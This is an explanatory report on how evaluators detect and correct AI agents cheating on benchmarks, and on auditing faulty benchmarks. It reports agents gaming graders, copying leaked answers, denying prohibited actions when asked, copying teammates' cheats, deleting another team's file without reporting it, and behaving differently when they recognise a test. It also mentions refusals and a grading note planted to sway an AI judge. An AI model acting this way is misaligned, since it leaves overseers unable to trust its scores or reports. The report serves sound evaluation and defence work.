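Even if a task is new and private, an agent can cheat during the run by finding the answer or fooling the grader, and the deliverable often doesn't show it. A quote for £7,947 looks the same whether the agent calculated the total from the price list or copied it from a spreadsheet left behind by an earlier attempt. The transcript shows which files the agent opened, so evaluators search transcripts for cheating.

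### What CAISI found in its own records

In December 2025, CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) divides the cheats into solution contamination and grader gaming, and gives the share of runs that agents passed by cheating.

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Type | Share of runs |
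|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Found published solutions online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Looked up a later version of the software | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Passed the tests without a real repair | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | Caused the required effect without using the vulnerability | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

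These are minimum figures, since the search may have missed cases. They are also averages over models that behaved very differently. CAISI tested five models on 498 of the SWE-bench tasks, and all five cases of grader gaming came from OpenAI's o4-mini. They raised its score by about one percentage point, which could change the order of two closely matched models. Both cases of looking up a later version came from OpenAI's o3 and raised its score by about 0.4 points. On CVE-Bench, several models cheated on the same few tasks, so those tasks were probably flawed.

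Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess was right. Failed attempts don't inflate a score, but they suggest that an agent might also guess on a task where guessing works.

All these runs involved programming or security, and a program graded them, so the rates provide little evidence about office work judged by people. People can't be fooled in the same ways, but they may still fail to notice when an agent passes off a picture as a render.

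### How the review tool works

CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it built a tool in which AI models review them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it works:

1. The evaluators write a rubric for each benchmark, listing the known ways to cheat on it. Each category has examples of what to include and exclude. For the lighting quote, reviewers might have to include copying a finished quote from an earlier attempt but exclude opening last year's price list. An "other" category covers cheating that nobody anticipated.
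2. Three reviewer models each receive the rubric, the transcript, the original score and the intended solution.
3. Each reviewer lists the categories that apply, with a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It also marks whether the cheating led directly to a pass.
4. The tool averages the reviewers' confidence and reports cases that average 5 or more.

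People then confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI published.

Giving reviewers the agent's score and the intended solution turned out to be important. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers often couldn't tell from the transcript whether the agent had passed, and they flagged legitimate solutions until they had the official one for comparison. A reference solution will help less with freelance design, where a professional's apartment plan is only one of many good answers. A reviewer that flagged every difference from that plan would flag nearly all honest work.

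CAISI began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any use of the internet. People then read the flagged transcripts, and CAISI refined the rubric. This order is sensible because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will probably never see a cheat that no reviewer flagged. Averaging the reviewers' scores, however, can miss a cheat that only one of them notices. If one reviewer gives an unusual cheat a confidence of 9 and the others give it 2 and 1, the average is 4 and the tool doesn't report it.

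*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a later joint guide by CAISI, UK AISI, METR and others. It warns that a reviewer model sometimes starts doing the task instead of grading it, or reports something that isn't in the transcript. Asking the model to cite the relevant passage reduces such false reports and makes them easier to check. The guide also advises evaluators to revalidate the whole tool whenever they change the reviewer model.

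Transcripts can also show why a score is too low. Dubois and colleagues investigated unexpectedly poor results on Cybench and found that agents had refused to do parts of the task. Searching for words like "sorry" and "dangerous" caught only some of the refusals, because models phrased them in many ways. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, an earlier review of 6,390 transcripts, also reported refusals and faulty use of tools.

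### Why most flags can be wrong

*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming tasks, found that an AI judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and that extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But when cheating is rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose agents cheat in 0.5% of 10,000 runs. A reviewer flags 90% of the cheats and 2% of the honest runs. It catches 45 of the 50 cheats but also flags 199 of the 9,950 honest runs, so only 45 of its 244 flags, about 18%, are right. In general, the share of correct flags is

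*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

where *b* is the share of runs with cheating, *d* the share of cheats the reviewer detects and *f* the share of honest runs it flags. If agents cheated in 15% of runs, the same reviewer would be right about 89% of the time. An evaluator therefore can't carry over a detector's reliability from a benchmark where cheating is common to one where it is rare.

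Using several reviewers helps. If two of three such reviewers had to agree to flag a run, and their mistakes were independent, about 80% of flags would be right and the group would catch 97% of the cheats. Real reviewer models probably share many mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The false alarms are tolerable if people check the flagged transcripts. At 15 minutes each, reading all 244 takes 61 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the full 10,000. A random sample of 50 would take 12.5 hours to read, but would have only a 22% chance of including any cheating.

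The missed cheats are harder to deal with. Dubois and colleagues recommend also checking a sample of the runs that the tool didn't flag. In this example, those 9,756 runs include only five cheats, so a random sample of 300 would have a 14% chance of containing at least one. Checking runs where cheating is likely is more efficient, and they suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps and at agents that solved hard tasks but failed easier ones.

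Comparing two detection methods can give a rough idea of how many cheats both missed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such a check on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An AI monitor found four cheats, and an inspection of unusually high scores found three, two of which the monitor also found. If the monitor caught the same two-thirds of all cheats, there were about six in total, one more than the five that the two methods found. This estimate is based on very few cheats and assumes that the methods miss different ones. Both methods would miss subtle cheats that didn't raise the score.

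Human reviewers can also dismiss a correct flag of cheating. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) at first thought an AI grader had wrongly accused Claude Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the agent's account of its work sounded honest. But the numbers in the agent's code differed from those in its account, and the difference changed what the solution did. Reviewers therefore need to check the files as well as the agent's explanations.

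### Looking for patterns across runs

CAISI's tool judges one transcript at a time. Meerkat, a system from 2026, sorts thousands of transcripts into clusters of similar ones, and an AI agent searches the most promising clusters for behaviour the evaluator described in words. This can reveal a pattern that no single transcript shows. For example, an agent that uses a product code found in none of the input files may have guessed it, but if the same code appears in forty runs, it probably came from a common source.

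The answer may come from the scaffold. For example, the scaffold's developer might put the correct total for the school's quote into the standing instructions. The model does nothing wrong by following them, but the score is worthless. The Meerkat study reported cheating by developers among the top entries on a leading agent benchmark. Evaluators can avoid this problem by running models in their own scaffold, though a model may still search for answers in any scaffold with web access. Public leaderboards that accept finished results from developers should therefore require the full transcripts, including the scaffold's instructions.

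*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode, reports that Meerkat found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs on Cybench. This figure can't be compared directly with CAISI's 0.3%, which is a share of all runs, including failures.

### How often agents cheat

In METR's 2025 figures, OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks, and in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because agents could see the whole scoring function, though the tasks may also have been harder and the scaffolds differed.

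In July 2026 the UK institute AISI reported that every model it had examined attempted a forbidden shortcut in its security tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes using an AI monitor to check the agents' actions and written reasoning. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) says the analysis covered five models with 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. Even if the monitor wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, those errors would account for fewer than ten of the 67.

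The 14.1% figure for GPT-5.4 is the share of runs with attempted cheating, so it doesn't show how many runs earned undeserved credit. AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, the published results include no successful cheats.

AISI found no consistent relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and attributes this to differences in training. CAISI's *Background* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common benchmarks, which an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often. Capability may matter more on impossible tasks because an agent needs skill to find a way to pass them, whereas AISI counted attempts to cheat, including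 clumsy ones.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the prohibited action, because it decides when to reason in writing. A reviewer therefore needs the record of the agent's actions.

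Kouremetis found successful cheating far more often than CAISI did. The study ran 22 models on 23 Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 transcripts individually. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of runs on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. They therefore passed by cheating in 15.4% of runs, about fifty times CAISI's rate for the same benchmark. CAISI's records included many older models that never cheated successfully, and Kouremetis used only some of the benchmark's tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much CAISI's tool missed. It does show that a low rate in 2025 doesn't justify skipping the check for cheating in 2026.

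The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions explicitly listed banned behaviour and warned of automatic failure, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Cheating rose for four models. Some of those increases may be chance, because each model had only about 23 runs per set of instructions, so one extra cheat raises its rate by more than four points.

The newest comparison is a tracker that Gray Swan, an AI safety firm, launched in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of its tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The tracker uses 25 scenarios designed to reveal cheating, so these rates are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often a model would cheat on ordinary work.

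### When agents can see each other's work

Evaluators usually test each agent separately, but companies increasingly use agents in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out whether cheating spreads between them. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions banned the only way to pass this test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

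Among agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, while 33% of those in teams cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling team members that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents got this sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated, compared with 4 out of 68 team agents without it. A harmless-looking line in a scaffold can therefore raise a model's cheating rate severalfold.

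When the team's shared record showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. When agents could see one cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

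According to Vaid, agents treat the acceptance of a cheat as permission. Agents could also see a method that worked in the record, which helps explain why many copied even rejected cheats. Since agents could never pass without cheating, these experiments probably exaggerate how fast cheating would spread on tasks that an agent can complete properly. Not every model copied the others. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

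Some evidence comes from less controlled settings. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. One agent found a flaw in the grader, and within 27 minutes other agents were exploiting it. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* urges caution about another case, in which agents shared shortcuts on a message board. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have had little effect. Vaid avoids this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat.

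Runs that share a record aren't independent. One cheat that spreads through a team of 100 may produce dozens of false successes, and a margin of error that treats the 100 runs as independent would be far too narrow. The evaluator would need to test several separate teams and, if one is affected, rerun that whole team.

### Shortcuts a good employee would take

An agent can use an unexpected method without cheating. For example, the agent preparing the school's quote might find last month's quote for the same customer and reuse its layout, as a sensible assistant would. A useful test is whether the shortcut would be available and acceptable in the real job. By this test, the agent may look up the lights' specifications online but not download the benchmark's answer file.

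CAISI had to change its rules for this reason. Its instructions for CVE-Bench had banned looking up any information about a vulnerability beyond what was provided. But human security researchers often download the affected software to inspect it, so CAISI now allows this and bans only outside analyses of the vulnerability and ready-made attacks. For Cybench, CAISI had also failed to tell agents that they couldn't look up published solutions. It is still right to count these lookups as cheating when scoring, since the result doesn't measure puzzle-solving, but they are weak evidence that a model disregards instructions. The clearer rules also reduced false alarms from CAISI's reviewers.

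Limiting internet access involves a similar trade-off. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents in security tests install software and visit approved sites. A complete ban would be unrealistic for freelance work. An interior designer may furnish a digital room with ready-made 3D chairs, and an agent should be able to do the same unless the client wants original furniture.

Some shortcuts harm people outside the task. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Checking only the free space would not have revealed the problem. An office benchmark that grades only the deliverable would miss this kind of damage, so its reviewers should also check what else the agent changed.

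In other cases, whether an action counts as cheating depends on the purpose of the evaluation. METR saw agents try to read an answer file that didn't exist, and counted this as cheating because the models may have learned the habit in training. That is reasonable in a study of behaviour, but the agents gained nothing, so the score doesn't need correcting.

### Correcting the score

Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks, ten of them by cheating. The corrected score depends on what the evaluator does with those ten:

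| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as successes | 40 / 100 | 40% |
| Count them as failures | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Drop them | 30 / 90 | 33% |
| Rerun them without the shortcut, with four successes | 34 / 100 | 34% |

Counting cheating runs as failures measures how often the agent did the work as intended. But it can underestimate ability, because the agent might have completed some of the ten tasks honestly. Dropping the runs assumes that these tasks were about as hard as the other 90. If the agent cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do, dropping those tasks makes the test easier.

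Rerunning is the best way to measure ability, but rerunning only the cheated attempts can overstate it. Suppose an agent always tries honestly first, succeeds 30% of the time, and cheats whenever it fails. Rerunning the cheated attempts gives it a second honest try at every task it failed, which raises its score to 30% + 70% × 30% = 51%. To avoid this, the evaluator has to close the shortcut and rerun every attempt at the affected tasks, including those that succeeded honestly. The evaluator should do the same for the other models in the comparison.

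How evaluators score cheated runs can greatly change the result. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. Counting cheats as failures, METR's usual method, gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours. Dropping the cheated runs gave 71 hours, but with a range of 13 to 11,400, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement. Publishing all three was still useful, because any one alone would have looked much more certain than it was.

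An automatic correction can make a score less accurate. In the earlier example with 50 cheats in 10,000 runs, suppose all 50 passed and agents honestly passed 40% of the other runs. Leaving the cheats in raises the score by 0.5 points. Failing every flagged run removes 45 false successes but also about 80 honest ones, so the score ends up about 0.75 points too low. This supports CAISI's advice to find and discard cheats by hand when they are rare, and to consider an AI judge that fails them automatically only when they are common.

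Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results. Otherwise they could pick whichever treatment favours the model they expect to win.

### Models that recognise a test

A transcript shows how an agent behaved during a test, but the agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. When peralice added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single artificial task. The line may also have hinted at what the evaluator wanted, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the model was hiding a tendency to cheat.

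If an agent cheats less because it recognises a test, its score is a better measure of what it can do. But if it could tell the test from real work, a lack of cheating in the test transcripts is weak evidence that it will work honestly for a client.

Agents can often tell from small details that they are being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention a benchmark of harmful requests in which error messages displayed a folder name containing the word "benchmark", which researchers noticed only later. A reviewer can search transcripts for comments such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. It found signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released alongside Fable 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should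 measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

If developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR therefore found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, and said that a future model that showed much less misbehaviour might be more worrying. But a clean record isn't always a bad sign, since the developer may have succeeded in making the model more honest. To distinguish honesty from hidden cheating, evaluators need evidence from outside the test, such as the incidents that OpenAI found by monitoring its staff's use of the model and shared with METR.

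## Auditing the benchmark itself

Some cheating is possible only because a task is faulty. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, for example, several models cheated on the same few tasks. Other faults make agents fail despite good work. To find both kinds of fault, auditors examine the tasks and the grader rather than the agents.

### Good work that fails and bad work that passes

For each task, an auditor has to find out whether correct work can fail and whether work that doesn't do the task can pass.

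Suppose a program grades the school's lighting quote by checking one cell for £7,947. An agent that adds a row to explain the discount pushes the total into the next cell, so its correct quote fails. The discount rules may also be unclear. In the expected answer, the 10% discount applies to the lights but not to the delivery charges. If the rules don't mention delivery, an agent could reasonably take 10% off everything, arrive at £7,933.50 and fail.

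Suppose the evaluator made the blank template by deleting the rows from the finished quote but forgot to delete the total. An agent passes if it returns the template untouched or puts the right total under the wrong prices.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separates faults in the task from faults in the grading. A benchmark has *task validity* if agents with the ability being tested can complete its tasks and agents without it cannot. It has *outcome validity* if the grader passes the work exactly when the agent has completed the task. The unclear discount rule and the leftover total are faults in the task, while checking a single cell is a fault in the grading.

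Both kinds of fault make agents look more alike than they are. If every agent passes a share *g* of the tasks because of faults and fails a share *b* because of faults, an agent that can really do a share *p* of such work scores

*g* + (1 − *g* − *b*) × *p*

With *g* at 20% and *b* at 10%, agents that can do 60% and 40% of the work score 62% and 48%. The scores rank the agents correctly, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. The ranking can be wrong if some agents benefit from the faults more than others.

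### How auditors find faulty tasks

The most direct way to check a task is to have an expert do it without seeing the reference answer. If the results differ, the expert made a mistake, the reference answer is wrong, or the brief allows more than one reading. Mercor found a minor problem in one task out of ten this way. But redoing all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, at an average of 28.9 hours each, would take about 6,900 hours.

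A statistical search takes much less work, because evaluators already have the scores. On a sound task, agents that do well overall should succeed more often than agents that do badly. Suppose four of the five weakest agents pass the school's quote but only one of the five strongest does. The strong agents may be failing because they add a row to explain the discount. Even if ability made no difference on this task, the strong agents would do this badly about 10% of the time by chance, so the pattern justifies examining the task but not deleting it.

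Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong searched benchmarks for flawed questions. They flagged questions that unusually many models got wrong, and had a language model review them before people did. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws. One grader accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Correcting one benchmark moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

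The 84% is the share of flags that were right, not the share of faulty questions that the search found. A more recent study suggests that a search can be very accurate and still miss most faults. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a test of 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, an old multiple-choice exam. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, which differed from the official one. The official answer was wrong in all 63 cases that the researchers could settle. But an earlier expert review had found 85 wrong answers among the 5,406 questions, and the models' unanimous disagreement exposed only 34 of them.

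Statistical searches also need some successes. The first results on the Remote Labor Index included too few to tell a faulty project from a hard one.

Another easy test is to run an agent that does nothing, so that it submits an empty folder or the untouched template. Any pass reveals a fault in the benchmark, unless doing nothing is the right response. Zhu and colleagues tried this on the airline tasks in tau-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some customers make requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passed any agent that left the booking alone. An agent that returned empty responses therefore passed 38% of the tasks, while one based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The evaluator could fix this by also checking that the agent explained the refusal to the customer.

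Running the reference solution through the grader tests for the opposite fault, which is rejecting correct work. The solution should pass, but a pass shows only that the grader accepts one correct answer, and the grader would still reject the quote with the extra row.

Checklists help designers remember these tests. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria. According to Stanford HAI's *What Makes A Good AI Benchmark* (2024), most of them scored highest for design and lowest for implementation. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist specifically for tests of agents and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had faults in their tasks, seven had faults in their grading, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. Zhu and colleagues then measured some of the effects:

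| Benchmark | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| tau-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing scores 38% |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software jobs | An agent can score 100% without completing any job |
| KernelBench, code for graphics processors | Scores for correct code are 31 points too high |
| WebArena, tasks on websites | Scores are 5.2% too high |

They also used the checklist to improve CVE-Bench during its development, which reduced overestimation by 33 points. But the checklist only helps if designers follow it. In July 2025 it already included a warning that an agent might pass by listing every possible answer. APEX-Agents appeared six months later with rubrics that rewarded this, and Mercor fixed them only after models had exploited them.

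### Terminal-Bench 2 and audits by a model

An AI model can also read a benchmark's files and look for faults. Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, is a demanding test of this method because its designers had already spent an average of three hours reviewing each task and run an agent that tried to cheat on every one.

jonathanpgabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes giving Claude Opus 4.5 the instructions, files, reference solution and tests for each task. The model rated how well the tests covered the task, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave 15 tasks a 3 or lower. The author then checked those 15 by hand. Two were false alarms and three required expertise the author didn't have, which leaves ten faulty tasks, or 11% of the benchmark. In one, the agent had to recover lost changes to a website, but the finished files were already in a folder it could open. In another,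 the reference solution itself broke the instructions.

The author was a research fellow at Fulcrum, which makes a tool for auditing benchmarks, and so had an interest in showing that such audits work. But the author published the model's ratings and the notes on the flagged tasks, so anyone can check the result.

Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers separately proposed changes to 22 tasks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used these changes to measure how much an AI auditor misses. They excluded four routine changes and counted 21 faults in the other 18 tasks. Their auditor, which also read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks but had not seen the maintainers' changes, found 14 of these faults and partly identified three more.

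Wang and colleagues then audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. For each task, the auditor had to imagine giving the brief to five experienced people and judge whether most would produce work the grader accepts. A fault was major if no amount of expertise could make up for it, and minor if an expert could work out what was missing. The auditor found major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 38.4% of those involving professional work. The table shows two of the office benchmarks and, for comparison, Terminal-Bench 2.

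| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Major fault | Only minor faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, public tasks | 220 | 80 (36%) | 95 (43%) |
| TheAgentCompany | 100 | 34 (34%) | 27 (27%) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | 5 (6%) | 19 (21%) |

Some of these flags are false alarms. People checked 56 major findings from well-known benchmarks and judged 73% fully right and 91% at least partly right. With so few findings, the 73% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points.

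The GDPval figure is also harder to interpret than the others. The auditor looked for briefs that leave out something the grader requires, but GDPval's graders compare two pieces of work and can usually pick the better one even if the brief is vague. A vague brief may still favour the professional, who knew what the request meant because professionals wrote the tasks. The 36% is therefore a good reason for OpenAI to recheck those 80 tasks, but it doesn't mean 36% of the comparisons were worthless.

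The audit probably missed faults too. OpenAI found about 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified after examining only 138. The AI auditor flagged 57 of all 500 tasks when working from the task files alone, so it missed at least 25 of the tasks OpenAI found faulty, unless OpenAI was too strict. When Wang and colleagues' auditor could also read transcripts, the share of tasks in which it found a major fault rose by 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks.

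Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2. An auditor that has seen agents fail a task may be too quick to call it faulty, and deleting tasks that agents fail will always raise their scores. Wang and colleagues tested for this bias and say that agents' failures don't explain the extra findings. Even so, evaluators should have people confirm the faults before publishing the higher score.

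### Errors in 42% of FrontierMath

Epoch AI found serious faults in its own benchmark FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems that take a specialist hours or days to solve. A program checks the answers, so grading is simple if the reference answers are right. Epoch had expected errors in about one problem in 20. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, it reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were right.

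Epoch AI released a corrected version a month later, after human review. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes, from which readers can calculate the original totals. Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch corrected or removed 147 problems (42%), about eight times as many as it had expected. The share is higher than in May, perhaps partly because the May notice counted only fatal errors. If a third of the reference answers were wrong, a mathematician who solved every problem correctly would have scored only about 67%. Readers could easily have mistaken that ceiling for a limit on what AI could do.

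Epoch corrected most of the faulty problems and deleted only 12. But the faults had gone unnoticed since 2024, even though experts wrote and vetted the problems. Few outsiders could have caught them, because Epoch has published only 12 problems, and OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to some of the rest.

### Epoch AI's reviews of other benchmarks

Epoch now also audits other organisations' benchmarks. In July 2026 it was recruiting a researcher to publish critiques, and in October it launched Benchmark Reviews. Stewart, writing in Epoch's newsletter, describes Benchmark Reviews as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch grades a benchmark Verified or Flawed, or decides that it doesn't have enough information. Mantell and Stewart report that, in the results announced on 23 October, one benchmark was Verified, three were Flawed and four didn't have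 enough information.

Four verdicts are too few to estimate how many benchmarks are flawed, especially since Epoch may have started with ones it had doubts about. A buyer who relies on scores from the four benchmarks Epoch couldn't judge has to trust the evaluator. An evaluator that keeps its tasks private could still let an outside reviewer read them in confidence.

Epoch builds benchmarks that compete with those it reviews, so it has an interest in finding fault with them. It is some reassurance that Epoch also published a 42% error rate for its own FrontierMath benchmark. Another Epoch benchmark, EBR-bench, tests whether models learn from experience by having them repeatedly play a complex board game. Epoch launched it around the start of July, and by October GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break it. An audit can therefore go out of date when a stronger model appears.

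### Keeping the agent away from the answers and the grader

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley showed that an agent could score highly on eight agent benchmarks without solving their tasks. Evaluators can prevent much of this in how they set up the test.

The most important step is to separate the agent from the grader. The agent works on a machine that contains only what a person doing the job would have. When it finishes, the evaluator shuts off its access and copies the deliverable to a second machine, which holds the grading program and the reference answer. This keeps the agent from editing the program or reading the answer. The evaluator should also open the deliverable with macros turned off, because a spreadsheet can contain code that would run on the grading machine.

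Agents' Last Exam hides the answer on the agent's own machine. This is less safe than keeping the answer off the machine, because a fault in the permissions would expose it to the agent.

Answers can also be left over from an earlier step. Zhu and colleagues describe how KernelBench left correct results in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them, and recommend clearing all data between tasks. Before releasing the school's quote, the evaluator could also search every file the agent will receive for "7947", which would find the total left in the template.

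An AI judge has to read the agent's work, so the agent can still influence it even when the two run on separate machines. For example, a spreadsheet might include a note claiming that the quote meets every requirement. The evaluator can instruct the judge to ignore such claims, but should also check that it does.

To test the grader before release, the evaluator can prepare deliverables whose correct verdict is already known:

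| Test deliverable | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Empty folder | Fail |
| Untouched template | Fail |
| Right total under wrong prices | Fail |
| Wrong total, with a note claiming that all checks passed | Fail |
| Reference quote | Pass |
| Correct quote with an extra row for the discount | Pass |
| Correct quote with the columns in another order | Pass |

This takes perhaps an hour for a quote, and the evaluator can reuse most of the ideas for other tasks. A few deliverables can expose a fault but can't show that faults are rare. If a grader rejects 60 varied examples of bad work, it could still be passing up to about 5% of similar ones. The examples also cover only the tricks that somebody thought of. Having an agent try to cheat will uncover others, but Terminal-Bench 2's designers did this and still missed some. Evaluators should therefore repeat it with each new generation of models.

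### Whether a fault affected published scores

If an agent has to exploit a fault deliberately, the fault's existence doesn't show that any published score relied on it. For example, an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without doing any of the jobs, but someone would have to read the transcripts to find out whether a particular model did so.

Faults in a benchmark can distort scores even when no agent cheats. A grader that rejects correct quotes because they have an extra row lowers the scores of honest agents, and one that passes empty responses rewards agents that give up. In published results on SWE-bench Verified, incomplete tests accepted wrong repairs. Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 places on the benchmark's leaderboard were incorrect as a result.

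If only the grader is faulty, the evaluator can measure the effect of the fault by fixing the grader and regrading the stored deliverables, without running the agents again. If the brief is unclear, the agents have to redo the task, because a clearer brief might have led them to do different work.

### Repairing a benchmark that people already use

jonathanpgabor suggests treating benchmarks like software, with small numbered updates that fix known faults and require new runs only on the tasks that changed. A reader who maintains benchmarks objected in a comment that developers often withdraw old models, which makes new runs impossible, and that people use benchmarks to compare results over time. Koyejo and Truong also met some resistance. According to Stanford HAI, many benchmark developers agreed that measurements should be more reliable but were reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

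Reporting a separate score on the unchanged tasks would solve part of the problem. Epoch left 203 of FrontierMath's 350 original problems unchanged, so an old model's results on those are still valid and comparable with a new model's if the test conditions match. Epoch also keeps the first version available, so readers can see which version an old score refers to.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". A leaderboard would publish its scores along with its audit results, any requirements that the tests assume but the briefs don't state, its checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. The second score would show buyers whether a model's lead depends on faulty tasks. But whoever chooses the cleaner set can influence the ranking, so the auditor should choose it, and decide how to score cheated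 runs, before seeing the results.

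## Who runs the test and who reports the score

Anyone who writes the tasks, chooses which ones count, sets up the agents, grades the work or decides which results to publish can influence a ranking. In the main tests of office work, organisations that also earn money from AI developers often make these decisions.

| Test | Who supplied the tasks | Who ran the agents | Who graded | Interest in the results |
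|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers | Center for AI Safety | People, managed by Scale Labs | Scale AI sells data to AI developers |
| APEX-Agents | Mercor's experts | Mercor | AI judge | Mercor sells training data |
| GDPval | OpenAI's experts | OpenAI | Professionals | OpenAI sells some of the models |
| AA-Briefcase | Industry experts | Artificial Analysis | AI judges | Announcement names no sponsor |
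| Epoch Automation Reports | Epoch's staff | Epoch | Epoch | Epoch does paid work for AI developers |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professionals | Berkeley, for the first results | Mostly programs | Snorkel AI, a data company, helps fund it |

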